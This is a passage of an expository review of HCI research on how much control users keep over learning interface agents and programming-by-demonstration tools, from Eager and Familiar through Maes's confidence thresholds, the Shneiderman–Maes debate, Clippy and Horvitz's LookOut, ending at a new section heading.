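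When both Familiar and multiple selection were available, most people preferred multiple selection. All eight participants who did the calendar task or explained how they would do it chose multiple selection. Only three also used Familiar, and one of them gave up on it. All nine participants used Familiar for the images, but no other tool could automate the "Save as" step. Apart from that step and the steps next to it, they used Familiar for one subtask and multiple selection for 19.

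None of Familiar's participants reported a loss of control. Paynter thought this was because they knew the applications, needed real help with long tasks, and were free not to use Familiar. "Having taken the initiative," he wrote, "they were more likely to feel in control." The explanation is plausible, but Eager's participants had also clicked before it took over. Unlike Familiar's participants, they had no tutorial and no warning that such a program existed, so preparation could explain the result equally well.

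Users who don't complain may not have noticed that anything went wrong. One man, who was in a hurry and did not understand Familiar's commands well, accepted a wrong prediction and created a program that uploaded the same image sixty times instead of uploading every image once. Paynter did not point out the mistake, and the man repeated it in the next task. He never found out that the result was wrong, although he had started the recording and seen the prediction before accepting it.

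Two experienced participants preferred multiple selection and Excel's AutoFill, which extends a series across cells, because they knew exactly what data these tools would enter. Paynter points out that AutoFill did not display all the data in advance. It did show the original values, the last cell it would fill and that cell's new value, which was enough for them to judge the rest. It also let them choose the end point by eye, which neither Eager's highlights nor Familiar's list of commands allowed.

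### Flash Fill and the visibility of an inferred program

Microsoft brought programming by demonstration to a mass-market product with Flash Fill, a feature of Excel 2013. If a column contains full names and the user starts typing surnames in the next column, Excel infers the transformation and displays the remaining surnames in grey. The user presses Enter to accept them or keeps typing to ignore them. Unlike Eager, Flash Fill previews the results for the whole column, so the user can see where it will stop.

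The user can't see the rule Excel has inferred. Suppose she types "Costa" beside "Ana Costa" and "Okafor" beside "Ben Okafor". Excel could be taking the last word or the second word. The two rules give different results only for longer names, such as "Rosa Maria Lind" in row 300, and she will catch a mistake there only if she looks that far down. Flash Fill enters plain text instead of a formula, so she can't inspect the rule afterwards either.

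In *Why Programming-by-Demonstration Systems Fail* (2009), Tessa Lau, who had helped build several systems that learned from demonstrations, argued that poor usability had kept such systems from wide adoption. Her advice included showing users a model of the program that they could understand, so that they had grounds to trust it, and making mistakes easy to correct. CoScripter, one of the systems she worked on, stored web tasks as lines of near-English that users could read and edit. But the man who uploaded one image sixty times had also seen readable commands, which help only users who understand them and take the time to check them.

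In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) tested two ways of helping people check an inferred program. One let users browse the different programs that fitted their examples. The other looked for data on which those programs gave different results and asked the user which result was right. In the surnames example, it would ask about Rosa Maria Lind. Both methods reduced errors without slowing people down, and participants had slightly more confidence in the results when the system asked questions. Eager never asked questions. Asking about the single doubtful row may be worth the interruption, although the participants in this study had asked for a program and Eager's had not.

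### Asking before, during or after the action

| System | When the user can agree or refuse | What tests found about control |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern | After the change, by undoing it | No user reactions in Cypher's account |
| Eager | After a preview of single steps, before the run | Discomfort when it took over |
| Metamouse | Before recording and at each step of the lesson | No complaints about eager prediction |
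| Turvy | At each new step, then once for the rest | Willingness to use it, but only under supervision |
| Familiar | Before recording and before each run | No reported loss of control |
| Flash Fill | After a preview of the results, before Excel enters them | Mayer and colleagues tested ways of checking programs, not felt control |

Consent is least informed when the user gives it before the demonstration. A user who chooses "Begin Recording" agrees to let the program watch her, but she can't yet know what it will infer. If the program asks at each step, she knows exactly what she is approving, although she may stop reading the questions if there are many. After the program has acted, she can judge the actual result, provided she notices it and can still reverse it.

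Consent is more complicated when people work together. In 2025 Claxton and Blackwell, at Cambridge, extended Eager's model to two people. If two colleagues share a list and one accepts a prediction, as in Eager, the other may see the list change without having agreed to it, as in Lantern.

The table doesn't establish that people feel more in control if they start the recording themselves. The complaints about a takeover came from users of Eager, which was always on, but the systems also differed in their tasks, their instructions and how much they showed. None of these studies varied the timing of consent while keeping the rest the same. A researcher could test the effect of timing by giving three groups the same version of Familiar, set to ask one group before the run, another at each step and the third only afterwards. Mayer and colleagues compared different versions of one system, but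 all their participants had already chosen to have a program do the work.

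## Mail and calendar agents with confidence thresholds

Most systems that learned from demonstrations asked the user to agree each time they took over a task. That is reasonable for a weekly chore, but e-mail and meeting invitations arrive all day, and each needs only a small decision. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok at the MIT Media Laboratory built agents that let the user give permission in advance, by setting how high an agent's confidence had to be before it suggested an action and how high before it acted alone.

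*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two prototypes, a "mail clerk" that learned how a user sorted messages and a "calendar manager" that learned how a user answered invitations. Both searched for habits over weeks or months, whereas Eager discarded a procedure after running it.

### How the agents predicted an action

An agent stored each situation it observed together with what the user did. For a message, it recorded details such as the sender, recipients, subject keywords, and whether the user had replied. The calendar agent in Kozierok and Maes (1992), *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, recorded 32 features of the meeting, of any conflicting meetings, and of the user's day and week. When a new invitation arrived, it found the five most similar situations in its memory and looked at what the user had done in them, rather than deriving rules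 from its records.

The agent measured similarity as a distance between the new situation and an old one. It compared the two feature by feature, multiplied each difference by a weight, and added up the results. A feature had a high weight if its current value had predicted the user's actions well. Two values counted as close if they had usually led to the same action, so two senders whose messages the user always deleted would be close even if they had nothing else in common.

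Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, work through an awkward case. A user files messages from David Fleming under "David" and messages about a hockey pool under "Hockey". Then David Fleming writes to her about the hockey pool. The four most similar old messages are two in the "David" folder, at distances of 0.8714 and 0.8892, and two in the "Hockey" folder, at 0.9086 and 0.9090. The agent scores each possible action by adding up 1/distance:

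- David: 1/0.8714 + 1/0.8892 ≈ 2.272
- Hockey: 1/0.9086 + 1/0.9090 ≈ 2.201

It therefore predicts "David", but only just. To express how narrow the result is, the MIT agents calculated a confidence level:

confidence = (1 − (*d*/*n*) / (*D*/*N*)) × (*n* + *N*)/*m*

Here *m* is the number of old situations the agent consults. Among those within a maximum distance, *n* is the number in which the user took the predicted action, and *d* is the distance to the nearest of these. *N* and *D* are the same quantities for situations in which the user did something else, except that the agent sets *N* to 1 if there are none. The agent treats a negative result as zero.

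The first part of the formula is small when another action has almost as much support, and the second is small when few of the old situations are close enough to count. In the hockey example, the confidence is (1 − (0.8714/2) / (0.9086/2)) × 4/4, or about 0.04.

### The tell-me and do-it thresholds

The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent suggested an action if its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold, and carried it out without asking if its confidence was above the higher "do-it" threshold. The user could set different thresholds for different actions, and Maes and Kozierok suggested a higher do-it threshold for actions that were harder to reverse.

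Suppose a user sets the tell-me threshold at 0.3 and the do-it threshold at 0.8. Three messages arrive, and the agent predicts that she will file each one under "Invoices".

| The five most similar old messages | Confidence | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| One filed (distance 2), one deleted (distance 4), three too distant to count | (1 − (2/1) / (4/1)) × 2/5 = 0.2 | Keeps its prediction to itself |
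| Two filed (the nearer at distance 1), one deleted (distance 6), two too distant to count | (1 − (1/2) / (6/1)) × 3/5 = 0.55 | Offers to file the message |
| Four filed (the nearest at distance 2), one deleted (distance 5) | (1 − (2/4) / (5/1)) × 5/5 = 0.9 | Files the message |

The same agent could stay silent about one message, offer to act on the next, and act on its own on a third. It kept a list of its automated actions but showed it only when the user asked. A cartoon face in the corner of the screen looked busy while the agent was working. A user who missed the face and never opened the list would have had no more notice of the agent's actions than if it had acted silently.

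A fixed threshold also lets the agent do more on its own as it learns, and the user doesn't choose when that happens. In January, an agent with few examples might never reach a confidence of 0.8, but by June it might reach 0.8 for half her mail. Because the agent recalculated its weights only from time to time, for example overnight, it could offer to file a message on Monday and file a similar one on Tuesday without asking.

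### Seven agents and an invented research group

Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar agent on simulated data, which let them cover several months of meetings in a short time. They invented a professor, her director and six students, mostly based on real people. They gave each person a timetable and preferences, wrote a series of meeting requests, and decided in advance how each person would respond. Then they presented the requests and responses to seven agents and recorded the agents' predictions.

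Each agent's first five predictions were essentially random, but wrong predictions then became much rarer. Confidence in correct predictions began to rise, while confidence in wrong ones stayed low. One agent's task was easier because its user disliked regular weekly meetings, which gave it many similar requests to learn from. Kozierok and Maes present the results as graphs and give no overall accuracy rate.

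They also asked the agents twice to find a meeting time for the whole group. The first slot suited everyone. The second was less convenient for two people, but a manual check found no slot that would have suited everybody better.

These results show that confidence could separate good predictions from bad ones, which the thresholds depend on. They are not evidence about felt control, because the users were invented. Invented users also could not become careless, change their habits in response to a suggestion, or forget to read the list of automated actions. Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning. They had just begun to test the calendar agent on colleagues in their office, whom they planned to observe and interview. They based the claim in their abstract that the learning approach "ensures better user acceptability" on an argument about trust, not on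 anything users had said.

### Trust in an agent that starts out knowing nothing

Maes and Kozierok conceded that an agent which was sophisticated and autonomous from the first day would probably leave its user feeling a loss of control. They credited this point to Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and the best-known critic of such agents. They proposed an agent that started with almost no knowledge, like a new personal assistant. The user would see its suggestions improve, work out how it made them, and hand over tasks when she felt ready, or not at all.

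The agent could explain a suggestion by showing the user similar past situations and what she had done in them. This is easier to follow than a formula, and it may also help users feel in control. Erickson argues that people feel in control to the degree that they can understand what is happening, predict what comes next and change it.

Eager's first-time users had no such preparation. If Maes and Kozierok were right, these users might have been calmer after a month of correct suggestions, but neither study tested this.

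A month of correct suggestions is also better evidence about ordinary messages than about unusual ones. Suppose the agent has correctly filed fifty invoices from one supplier, and the supplier then sends a message with a similar subject line but threatens to go to court. If the agent doesn't record the feature that makes this message different, its confidence score will be as high as before. By then the user has good reason to trust the agent, so she is less likely to check.

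The argument also depends on the agent learning from the person it serves. Maes's 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, excerpted by Elon University, adds that an agent can learn from other users' agents. That would make a new agent useful sooner but shorten the period in which its user gets to know it. *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces* (2009), by Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues, describes RADAR, a later office assistant. Most of RADAR's agents watched experts do a task and then helped other people with similar tasks, so those people could not recognise their own habits in what the software did.

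### What a threshold leaves out

The confidence level is a score based on comparing distances and counts rather than a probability, so 0.9 doesn't mean that the agent will be right nine times out of ten. A user can't tell from the number how many mistakes she is agreeing to. Kozierok and Maes knew that choosing thresholds would be hard, and planned to show users graphs of their agent's past right and wrong predictions to help them decide where to set them.

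Even a perfect probability would not show how much harm a mistake would do. The formula could give a confidence of 0.9 both to filing a newsletter, where a mistake would waste a few seconds of the user's time, and to declining a job interview, where a mistake could lose her the job. Setting a higher threshold for declining than for filing helps, but the same threshold then applies to interviews and sales presentations. Kozierok and Maes also imagined a user who let the agent act alone only on meetings that were at least a certain time away, which would leave her time to correct it. Horvitz (1999), at Microsoft, proposed a rule that deals with the problem more directly by weighing an action's expected benefit against its expected harm.

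The thresholds don't determine whether the user notices a mistake either. She can open the list of automated actions and mark one as wrong ("don't do this action again"), but Maes and Kozierok describe this as a way to teach the agent, not to reverse what it did. By the time she reads the list, the other people may have made new plans.

The user may also not notice when the agent has failed to act. In the hockey example, an MIT agent would probably do nothing, and as Fleming and Cohen point out, the user would have to realise that the message was still in her inbox. This matters most when the agent is usually reliable, because she has stopped filing messages herself.

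Fleming and Cohen proposed a third setting, the "bother" threshold, which controls when the agent may interrupt with a question. If two actions have similar scores, the agent shows both and asks the user which is right. It then offers to turn the answer into an editable rule, such as filing everything about the hockey pool under "Hockey". The agent puts less urgent questions in a box at the corner of the screen until the user has time to answer. Fleming and Cohen expected visible rules to give users a better sense of control than hidden calculations, but their position paper contains no user test.

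An agent can also predict correctly what a user will do and still be wrong about whether she wants it done for her. She may always move a meeting that clashes with her boss's, but want only a warning so that she can move it herself. *Polite Personal Agents* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2006) compared a confidence-based calendar agent with one that also learned whether its user preferred a warning, a suggestion or an action, and whether it could interrupt her. The comparison used 39 sets of interaction data built from the preferences of 12 interviewees. The confidence-based agent gave the kind of help the user wanted about 60 per cent of the time, and the other agent about 70 per cent.

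The confidence-based agent did badly when a user wanted only warnings about a frequent problem, because the frequency made the agent confident enough to go beyond a warning. Better learning would make this worse, since a more confident agent acts more often. However, the comparison used stated preferences and did not measure how people felt when an agent acted against those preferences.

### Shneiderman's case for direct manipulation

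Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user acts on visible objects and sees each effect immediately. He and Maes debated the merits of agents at two conferences in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

He demonstrated FilmFinder, a program that displays some 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. When the user moves a slider to exclude long films, the dots disappear within a tenth of a second. If she has excluded too many, she moves the slider back. Each change follows immediately from her own movement, so she never has to ask what the program did or why.

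Predictability was central to Shneiderman's objection to agents. He argues in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997) that when software makes a surprising change, people have to stop and find out what happened, and may become anxious because they can't predict the next change or restore the previous state. He concedes that asking permission first helps, but the question may still interrupt their thinking and annoy them. By this reasoning, Maes's agents may surprise the user when their confidence is above the do-it threshold and disturb her when it is between the two thresholds.

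He also insisted on responsibility, arguing that people who can foresee the effects of their actions can accept responsibility for them and take satisfaction in the result. He complained that press reports often blamed "the computer" for failures that programmers or operators had caused, and he thought talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged this habit.

An accident at one of the debates illustrated the problem. Maes had suggested that an autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was photographing the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred because the camera focused on the centre of the frame, which was usually a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving too little feedback.

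His alternative was the control panel, on which people set parameters for automatic processes, as drivers do with cruise control. A confidence threshold is such a parameter, so the two designs are closer than the debate suggested. But a user who sets a threshold of 0.8 can't tell which messages the agent will file tomorrow, whereas a driver who sets cruise control to 100 kilometres an hour knows what the car will do.

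### Maes's reply, and what each side conceded

Maes replied that direct manipulation suits trained people working with well-organised data. The Web was neither organised nor stable, most of its users had no training, and they had more to keep track of every year. At some point, she argued, overloaded people have to delegate. A better interface doesn't remove that need, because people don't want to do some tasks at all. She said she wouldn't repair her car even if the engine had a perfect interface.

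She accepted that delegation means giving up some control, particularly over details, and said she didn't mind this if the job was done well enough. But she said "users must never feel out of control" and must be able to understand the agent and bypass it. One of her group's projects, an online marketplace called Kasbah, let users set firm limits. A student selling a CD could tell an agent to start at $12, go no lower than $9 and stop after two months. The student could not predict the sale price but knew it would not be below $9, whereas a confidence threshold does not limit how much a user can lose.

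When someone in the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes answered that she had chosen applications in which mistakes do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. This is a good defence of recommendations, which the user can ignore, but it is less convincing for an agent that answers meeting invitations, because other people act on the answer.

Both debaters softened their positions. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) is a set of written statements for the second debate. In hers, Maes predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation", but on stage she called the two approaches complementary. She imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user might like, much as Eager highlighted the next button. Her written statement had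 also presented responsibility for "every move the computer makes" as something people could leave behind, but in the debate she agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents.

Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and did not object to adaptive software that worked out of sight, provided that it didn't affect what users could predict. A car's engine adjusts to temperature and fuel mixture, but the driver still turns the key and presses the pedal. He also praised Firefly, a recommendation site from Maes's company, partly because he could see no agent on it.

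This compromise suits an engine better than a mail agent. The engine adapts so that the pedal always has the same effect, but when a mail agent adapts, messages that used to stay in the inbox go to a folder, and the user sees the difference. Hiding the agent would make the change harder to explain. Maes demands that users understand what an agent does, which rules out hiding it in this sense, even if it does not need a cartoon face.

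Neither speaker offered a test that compared how much control users felt under the two approaches. Shneiderman urged researchers to study "real users doing real tasks", but an audience member complained that Shneiderman's demonstrations were beside the point and that he should have shown agents going wrong. Eager would have been a useful example. In his paper from the same year, Shneiderman describes Cypher's test of Eager as an encouraging success that had proved hard to generalise, and doesn't mention the participants' discomfort.

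### Norman on comfort and feedback

In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1997) was more interested in what would make people comfortable with agents than in whether they should use them. He treated the feeling of control as one of the first problems to solve. He wanted agents to let people find out what had been done, keep private matters private, take no expensive action without explicit permission, and let people trace and undo whatever they disliked. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to achieve all this.

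Norman expected people to need less feedback as they grew more comfortable with an agent. At first they might want to hear about every action, but once they trusted the agent, full reports would annoy them, so they should be able to reduce the reports to a minimum. He thought they would always want full reports to be available, though, just as people like to be able to check their bank statements even if they seldom find an error. He pointed out that drivers took decades to accept the automatic choke and automatic transmission, which most of them later forgot about.

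This was only a prediction, and it has a weakness. If a user is comfortable only because he has missed a mistake, like the man who uploaded one image sixty times with Familiar, reducing the reports removes his best chance of discovering it. Norman's ban on expensive actions without permission is the better safeguard, because it works even for people who have stopped paying attention.

### Forty-two opinions on delegation

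The strongest evidence on how much people would delegate to such agents is a survey of 42 people in Argentina, reported in *User–interface agent interaction* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2004). Most had used calendar, search, news or database agents, some of which the researchers' own group had built. About a quarter knew only the assistants in Microsoft Office and answered partly from their expectations.

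Asked when an agent could act on their behalf, respondents gave these conditions:

| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| If they know exactly what it is going to do | 45% |
| Only if they ask it to | 36% |
| Only in situations that do not compromise them | 15% |
| Never | 4% |

Most respondents agreed that they "do not want to lose control of their computers", but some welcomed small automatic actions such as filling in calendar fields. 60 per cent accepted some unrequested action if they could predict it or it was safe, which supports Maes's claim that people will give up some control. Predictability was the most common condition, as Shneiderman would have expected. A do-it threshold doesn't meet that condition, because it depends on how certain the agent is about an action, not on how well the user can foresee it.

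Respondents answered a different question more cautiously. Only 22 per cent would allow an agent every type of assistance, including autonomous action, while 49 per cent would accept warnings and suggestions but no autonomous action. The two results are hard to reconcile unless many people who dislike autonomous action in general make exceptions for particular cases. A single do-it threshold for all actions would not allow for those exceptions.

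Experience may matter too. Seventy per cent of the inexperienced respondents wanted an agent that stayed in the background until they called it, compared with 30 per cent of the intermediate group and 20 per cent of the experts. This fits the idea that trust grows with use, but the groups were small, with about ten inexperienced people and five experts. The experts had also built agents, so they may have liked the idea before they used one. To find out whether use makes people more willing to delegate, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first week with an agent.

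## Microsoft's Office Assistant and LookOut

The mail and calendar agents built at MIT acted once their confidence passed the tell-me or do-it threshold, however busy the user was. At Microsoft Research, Eric Horvitz and his colleagues tried to weigh the benefit of helping users against the harm of disturbing them. Part of their work went into the Office Assistant, the animated paperclip better known as Clippy. A later project, LookOut, decided for each e-mail whether to do nothing, ask the user a question, or open the calendar without being asked.

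### How Lumière estimated whether someone needed help

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that tried to infer from a user's actions what she needed help with and whether she wanted it at that moment.

The team first checked whether people could do this. They gave Excel users a set of tasks and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and sometimes offer advice. As in the Turvy study, people played the part of the software. Experts in another room watched the users' screens and typed the advice.

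The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they were seldom certain. When their advice was wrong, users still took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice they gave less advice and introduced it with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x". The advice changed nothing in the spreadsheets and users could ignore it, but it still drew some of them away from what they had meant to do.

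The sessions also showed which behaviour suggested that a user was stuck, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, undoing the last action, or closing a dialog box as soon as it opened. None of these signs is conclusive, since a user may also pause to answer the phone. Lumière therefore combined them in a Bayesian network, a model that uses the probability of each sign under each possible cause to infer the likely causes from the signs.

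In an invented example, a user wants help at 20 of every 100 moments. She pauses at 12 of those 20, and also at 12 of the other 80, so a pause raises the probability that she wants help from 20 to 50 per cent. Suppose she has also just searched several menus, which she does five times as often when she wants help as when she doesn't. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, the probability rises to about 83 per cent.

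The prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem and gave less weight to older actions. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold she had set, a small window appeared with suggestions and a "volume control" for changing the threshold. If she ignored the window, it disappeared with an apology, quoted on Horvitz's web page *Lumiere Project* as "Sorry for the Bother...". Lumière did not offer help again until its estimate of her most likely problems had changed.

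### What reached Office 97

Microsoft released the Office Assistant with Office 97 in January 1997. It could recognise thousands of goals in each program, but it considered only the user's last few actions, kept no record of her skill, and did not combine her actions with the words of a question she typed.

Microsoft also left out the part of Lumière that decided when to offer help. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Assistant showed what it had inferred only when the user asked. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gives an example in the Microsoft blog post *More about learning from the past*. If someone chose "Print", cancelled, chose "Print" again and then clicked on the character, it would suggest help with printing.

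The Assistant did interrupt people in other ways. In *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, on Hardcore Software, Sinofsky considers its letter-writing help the real mistake. If a user opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, the paperclip displayed a message that she seemed to be writing a letter. If she accepted its help, Word opened a complicated series of forms whose options mostly went unused.

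If Horvitz and colleagues are right about Office 97, it made this offer without estimating whether the user needed help. Someone who types "Dear Maria" is very probably writing a letter, but the greeting doesn't show that she is having trouble with it. Lumière had separately estimated the user's goal and whether she wanted help.

Microsoft's staff disagreed about what went wrong. Sinofsky thinks the artificial intelligence of the time was inadequate, because Office had too many commands for the software to judge when help would be useful. He recalls that the researcher behind the Bayesian technology later told *The Economist* that Microsoft had not used enough of it. Neither compares the Assistant with a fuller version of Lumière.

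### Why people disliked the paperclip

Early tests of the Office Assistant did not predict the reaction to it. Microsoft began intensive usability research in early 1994, and Sinofsky remembers more praise from ordinary users than most people would now believe. Technical users were often hostile. Some wanted to turn the Assistant off immediately, while others said it might suit someone less experienced.

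Opinion of the Assistant was divided after its release. *Clippy and User Experience* (2004) quotes Chris Pratley, a Microsoft manager, who estimated that about half of people loved it and half hated it, and that a large share of the negative half felt strongly. He gave the figure from memory and described no sample, but it suggests that dislike was less universal than the jokes implied.

Microsoft withdrew the Assistant in stages. In April 2001, Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would come with it turned off, but users could turn it back on. The company said the new version was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful". Encyc's *Office Assistant*, a wiki article, dates the complete removal to Office 2007 and Office 2008 for Mac.

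Most of the recorded complaints are about something other than control:

- **Interruption.** InternetNews' *Microsoft Promoting Office XP's Usability With Web Campaign* mentions the Assistant appearing while someone was rushing to finish a story on deadline. In *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, published by SIGCIS, a historian contrasts it with the red underlining of misspelt words, which is also unrequested but which a writer can leave until she has time.
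- **Repetition.** The same article cites Pratley's remark that Microsoft had optimised the Assistant for first-time use. A suggestion that helps a beginner on Monday is a nuisance by Friday if it has appeared ten times.
- **Manner.** Experienced users found the character condescending. Luke Swartz's Stanford thesis *Why People Hate the Paperclip* found that an assistant's label, its appearance and its social behaviour, such as telling jokes, could all affect how people responded to it.
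- **Poor help.** Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent Failures*, a study of Clippy memes, describe the Assistant as falling "critically short" in its ability to assist.

The offer to help with a letter took the user's attention but did not change her document. The problem of control was clearer when users tried to get rid of the Assistant. Pratley admitted that bugs sometimes brought it back after people had turned it off, and that Microsoft did not fix them until Office XP. Better timing or advice would not have solved this problem, because the setting for turning the Assistant off did not always work.

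The Assistant was also hard to avoid because Microsoft used it to deliver routine messages, such as prompts to save a file. None of these accounts measured users' sense of control. Clippy's reputation is weak evidence of how people feel when software does their work for them, though it is good evidence that they resent repeated, badly timed offers of help.

### LookOut's choice between waiting, asking and acting

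In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz wanted to combine agents with direct manipulation, whereas Maes and Shneiderman had chosen between them in their debates. In a mixed-initiative design, either the person or the software may take the next step. His test case was LookOut, which ran alongside Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar program.

When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule something. It used a text classifier that Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked her whether she wanted help, or acted without asking.

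If LookOut went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time, counting "tomorrow" from the day the sender wrote the message. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If the message contained only a vague phrase such as "later in the week", LookOut showed that week and let the user choose a time. One of Horvitz's twelve principles recommends this restraint because doing less, but doing it correctly, spares the user from undoing a bad guess.

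Even LookOut's boldest action therefore left the final decision with the user. In the photographs example, a close equivalent would be listing all the new names above an "apply" button. When LookOut guessed wrong, it opened an unwanted window, whereas a wrong guess by the MIT calendar agent could send a colleague the wrong answer.

Horvitz's principles also included letting people start or stop the service easily and reject an offer with a natural gesture. A LookOut user could decline by closing the message or, in a version with speech and an animated character, by saying "go away". If she didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. It waited longer if the system estimated that she probably wanted help, or if it detected her saying "hmmm". Horvitz modelled this behaviour on a "courteous butler" who notices when someone is too busy even to reply.

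Users could also keep LookOut in a manual mode, in which it acted only when they clicked its icon. They could set the icon to show a red tick whenever LookOut would have acted on its own, and point at the icon to see a summary of the action. This let them judge its decisions for a few weeks before allowing it to act automatically.

LookOut also waited before offering anything. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before they turned to their calendars. The delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, rising steeply for medium-length messages and levelling off for long ones. LookOut used this curve by default, but could also learn an individual's pace or wait for a fixed time the user chose.

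### The expected-utility rule

LookOut based its choice on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the calendar opened. For each option, the calculation is

expected utility = *p* × (value if she wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value if she doesn't).

The software should choose the option with the highest result, so it acts only if acting beats both asking and doing nothing.

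Here is an invented example, with values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Option | Value if she wants the calendar | Value if she doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 1 − 0.7*p* |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.7 + 0.1*p* > 1 − 0.7*p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.375. Acting is better than asking when *p* > 0.7 + 0.1*p*, that is, when *p* is above about 0.78.

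If the software could not ask, it would act whenever *p* was above about 0.59. Letting it ask prevents unrequested actions when *p* is between 0.59 and 0.78, but adds interruptions when *p* is between 0.38 and 0.59, where the software would otherwise have stayed silent. This trade-off may suit users who care most about control but not those who care most about concentration.

The thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the software needs a higher probability before it acts. The threshold is lower on a large screen, where an unwanted window hides less of the user's work, and when the user is in a hurry, because failing to give wanted help then does more harm. The MIT agents' thresholds did not change with the user's circumstances.

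Now suppose that the user dislikes having the calendar opened for her, even when she wants it open. The example can include this by subtracting a cost for lost control from the value of acting, whether or not she wanted the calendar:

| Probability that she wants the calendar | Best option with no cost for lost control | With a cost of 0.1 | With a cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
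| 0.6 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 0.8 | Act | Ask | Ask |
| 0.9 | Act | Act | Ask |

If lost control lowers the value of acting by 0.1, the threshold for acting instead of asking rises from about 0.78 to about 0.89. If it lowers the value by 0.2, acting never beats asking. When the user certainly wants the calendar, acting is worth 1 and asking 0.8, so a loss of 0.2 cancels the whole benefit of not being asked. A more accurate classifier would then make no difference, because even software that was always right would do no better by acting than by asking.

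### Who decides what an interruption costs

Horvitz gave LookOut default values and let users change them. Users could also set the two thresholds directly, which is easier but less informative. Someone who chooses 0.78 as her threshold for action may hate mistakes or may not mind questions, so if her circumstances change, the software has too little information to adjust the threshold in the right direction.

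Many people would struggle to supply the values themselves. In the Argentine survey of 42 people, Schiaffino and Amandi found that 40 per cent couldn't identify situations where they would clearly prefer one kind of help to another. Most of these respondents had little experience of agents, so they would have to choose their settings when they were least able to.

Defaults are also hard to set. When Schiaffino and Amandi asked about interruptions, 10 per cent of respondents said they didn't mind them, and 14 per cent, about six people, said they would never tolerate them. The other 76 per cent would accept an interruption if the reason was important and relevant to them. Software that assumed by default that interruptions bother users only slightly would annoy the people who never want them, while software that assumed they bother users a lot would withhold warnings that most respondents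 would accept. A single default value wouldn't suit even the majority, because how much an interruption bothers them depends on what it is about.

Software can also try to infer the values. Hui and Boutilier (2006) designed a help system for text editing that estimated the user's type and current state, then calculated the expected utility of helping. Microsoft's later research project *The Assistant* included BusyBody, which used context to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. With inference, users don't have to choose the numbers themselves, but they have less control over them. The software can also misread users' actions, since someone may close a calendar window only because they are busy.

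In a group, an interruption may affect people other than the user who sets the values. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which tests the timing of agents' contributions to group chats, notes that an interruption there draws the attention of several people at once.

Researchers on CALO, an office assistant that SRI International developed in the 2000s with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, took up Horvitz's image of the butler. In 2009 Neil Yorke-Smith and colleagues on the project listed the qualities that proactive help should have. They listed being unobtrusive and being controllable separately, since an assistant could have one quality without the other. Most attempts to estimate how much interruptions disrupt users address only whether the assistant is unobtrusive.

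### Whether felt control can have a price

Subtracting 0.1 for lost control assumes that a user will accept some loss of control in exchange for saved effort. Some people do, since many of Schiaffino and Amandi's respondents accepted unrequested action if they could predict it. A designer could try to estimate how much to subtract by asking a user whether she would still rather approve each appointment if the agent were certain to be right, which rules out fear of mistakes as her reason. If she would, unrequested action bothers her at least as much as being asked does.

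A user's reaction to unrequested actions may change as they accumulate, though. One appointment entered without her asking might hardly bother her, but forty in a month might make her feel that someone else runs her calendar. Or she might get used to it, as Norman expected. A calculation that treats each message separately misses both effects unless the penalty it assigns to unrequested actions depends on what the software has already done.

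For other people, such as the few respondents who would never let an agent act for them, keeping control may matter more than any saving of effort. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.2 for lost control stops the software from ever acting, but a change in the other values can undo this. If the user is in a hurry and the value of even a welcome question drops to 0.5, the software will act under the same rule and penalty whenever *p* is above 0.75, even if she wanted it never to act. A fixed limit, like the cap on unrequested help in SpotMe, would still hold when the other values changed.

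### The missing cost in recent agents

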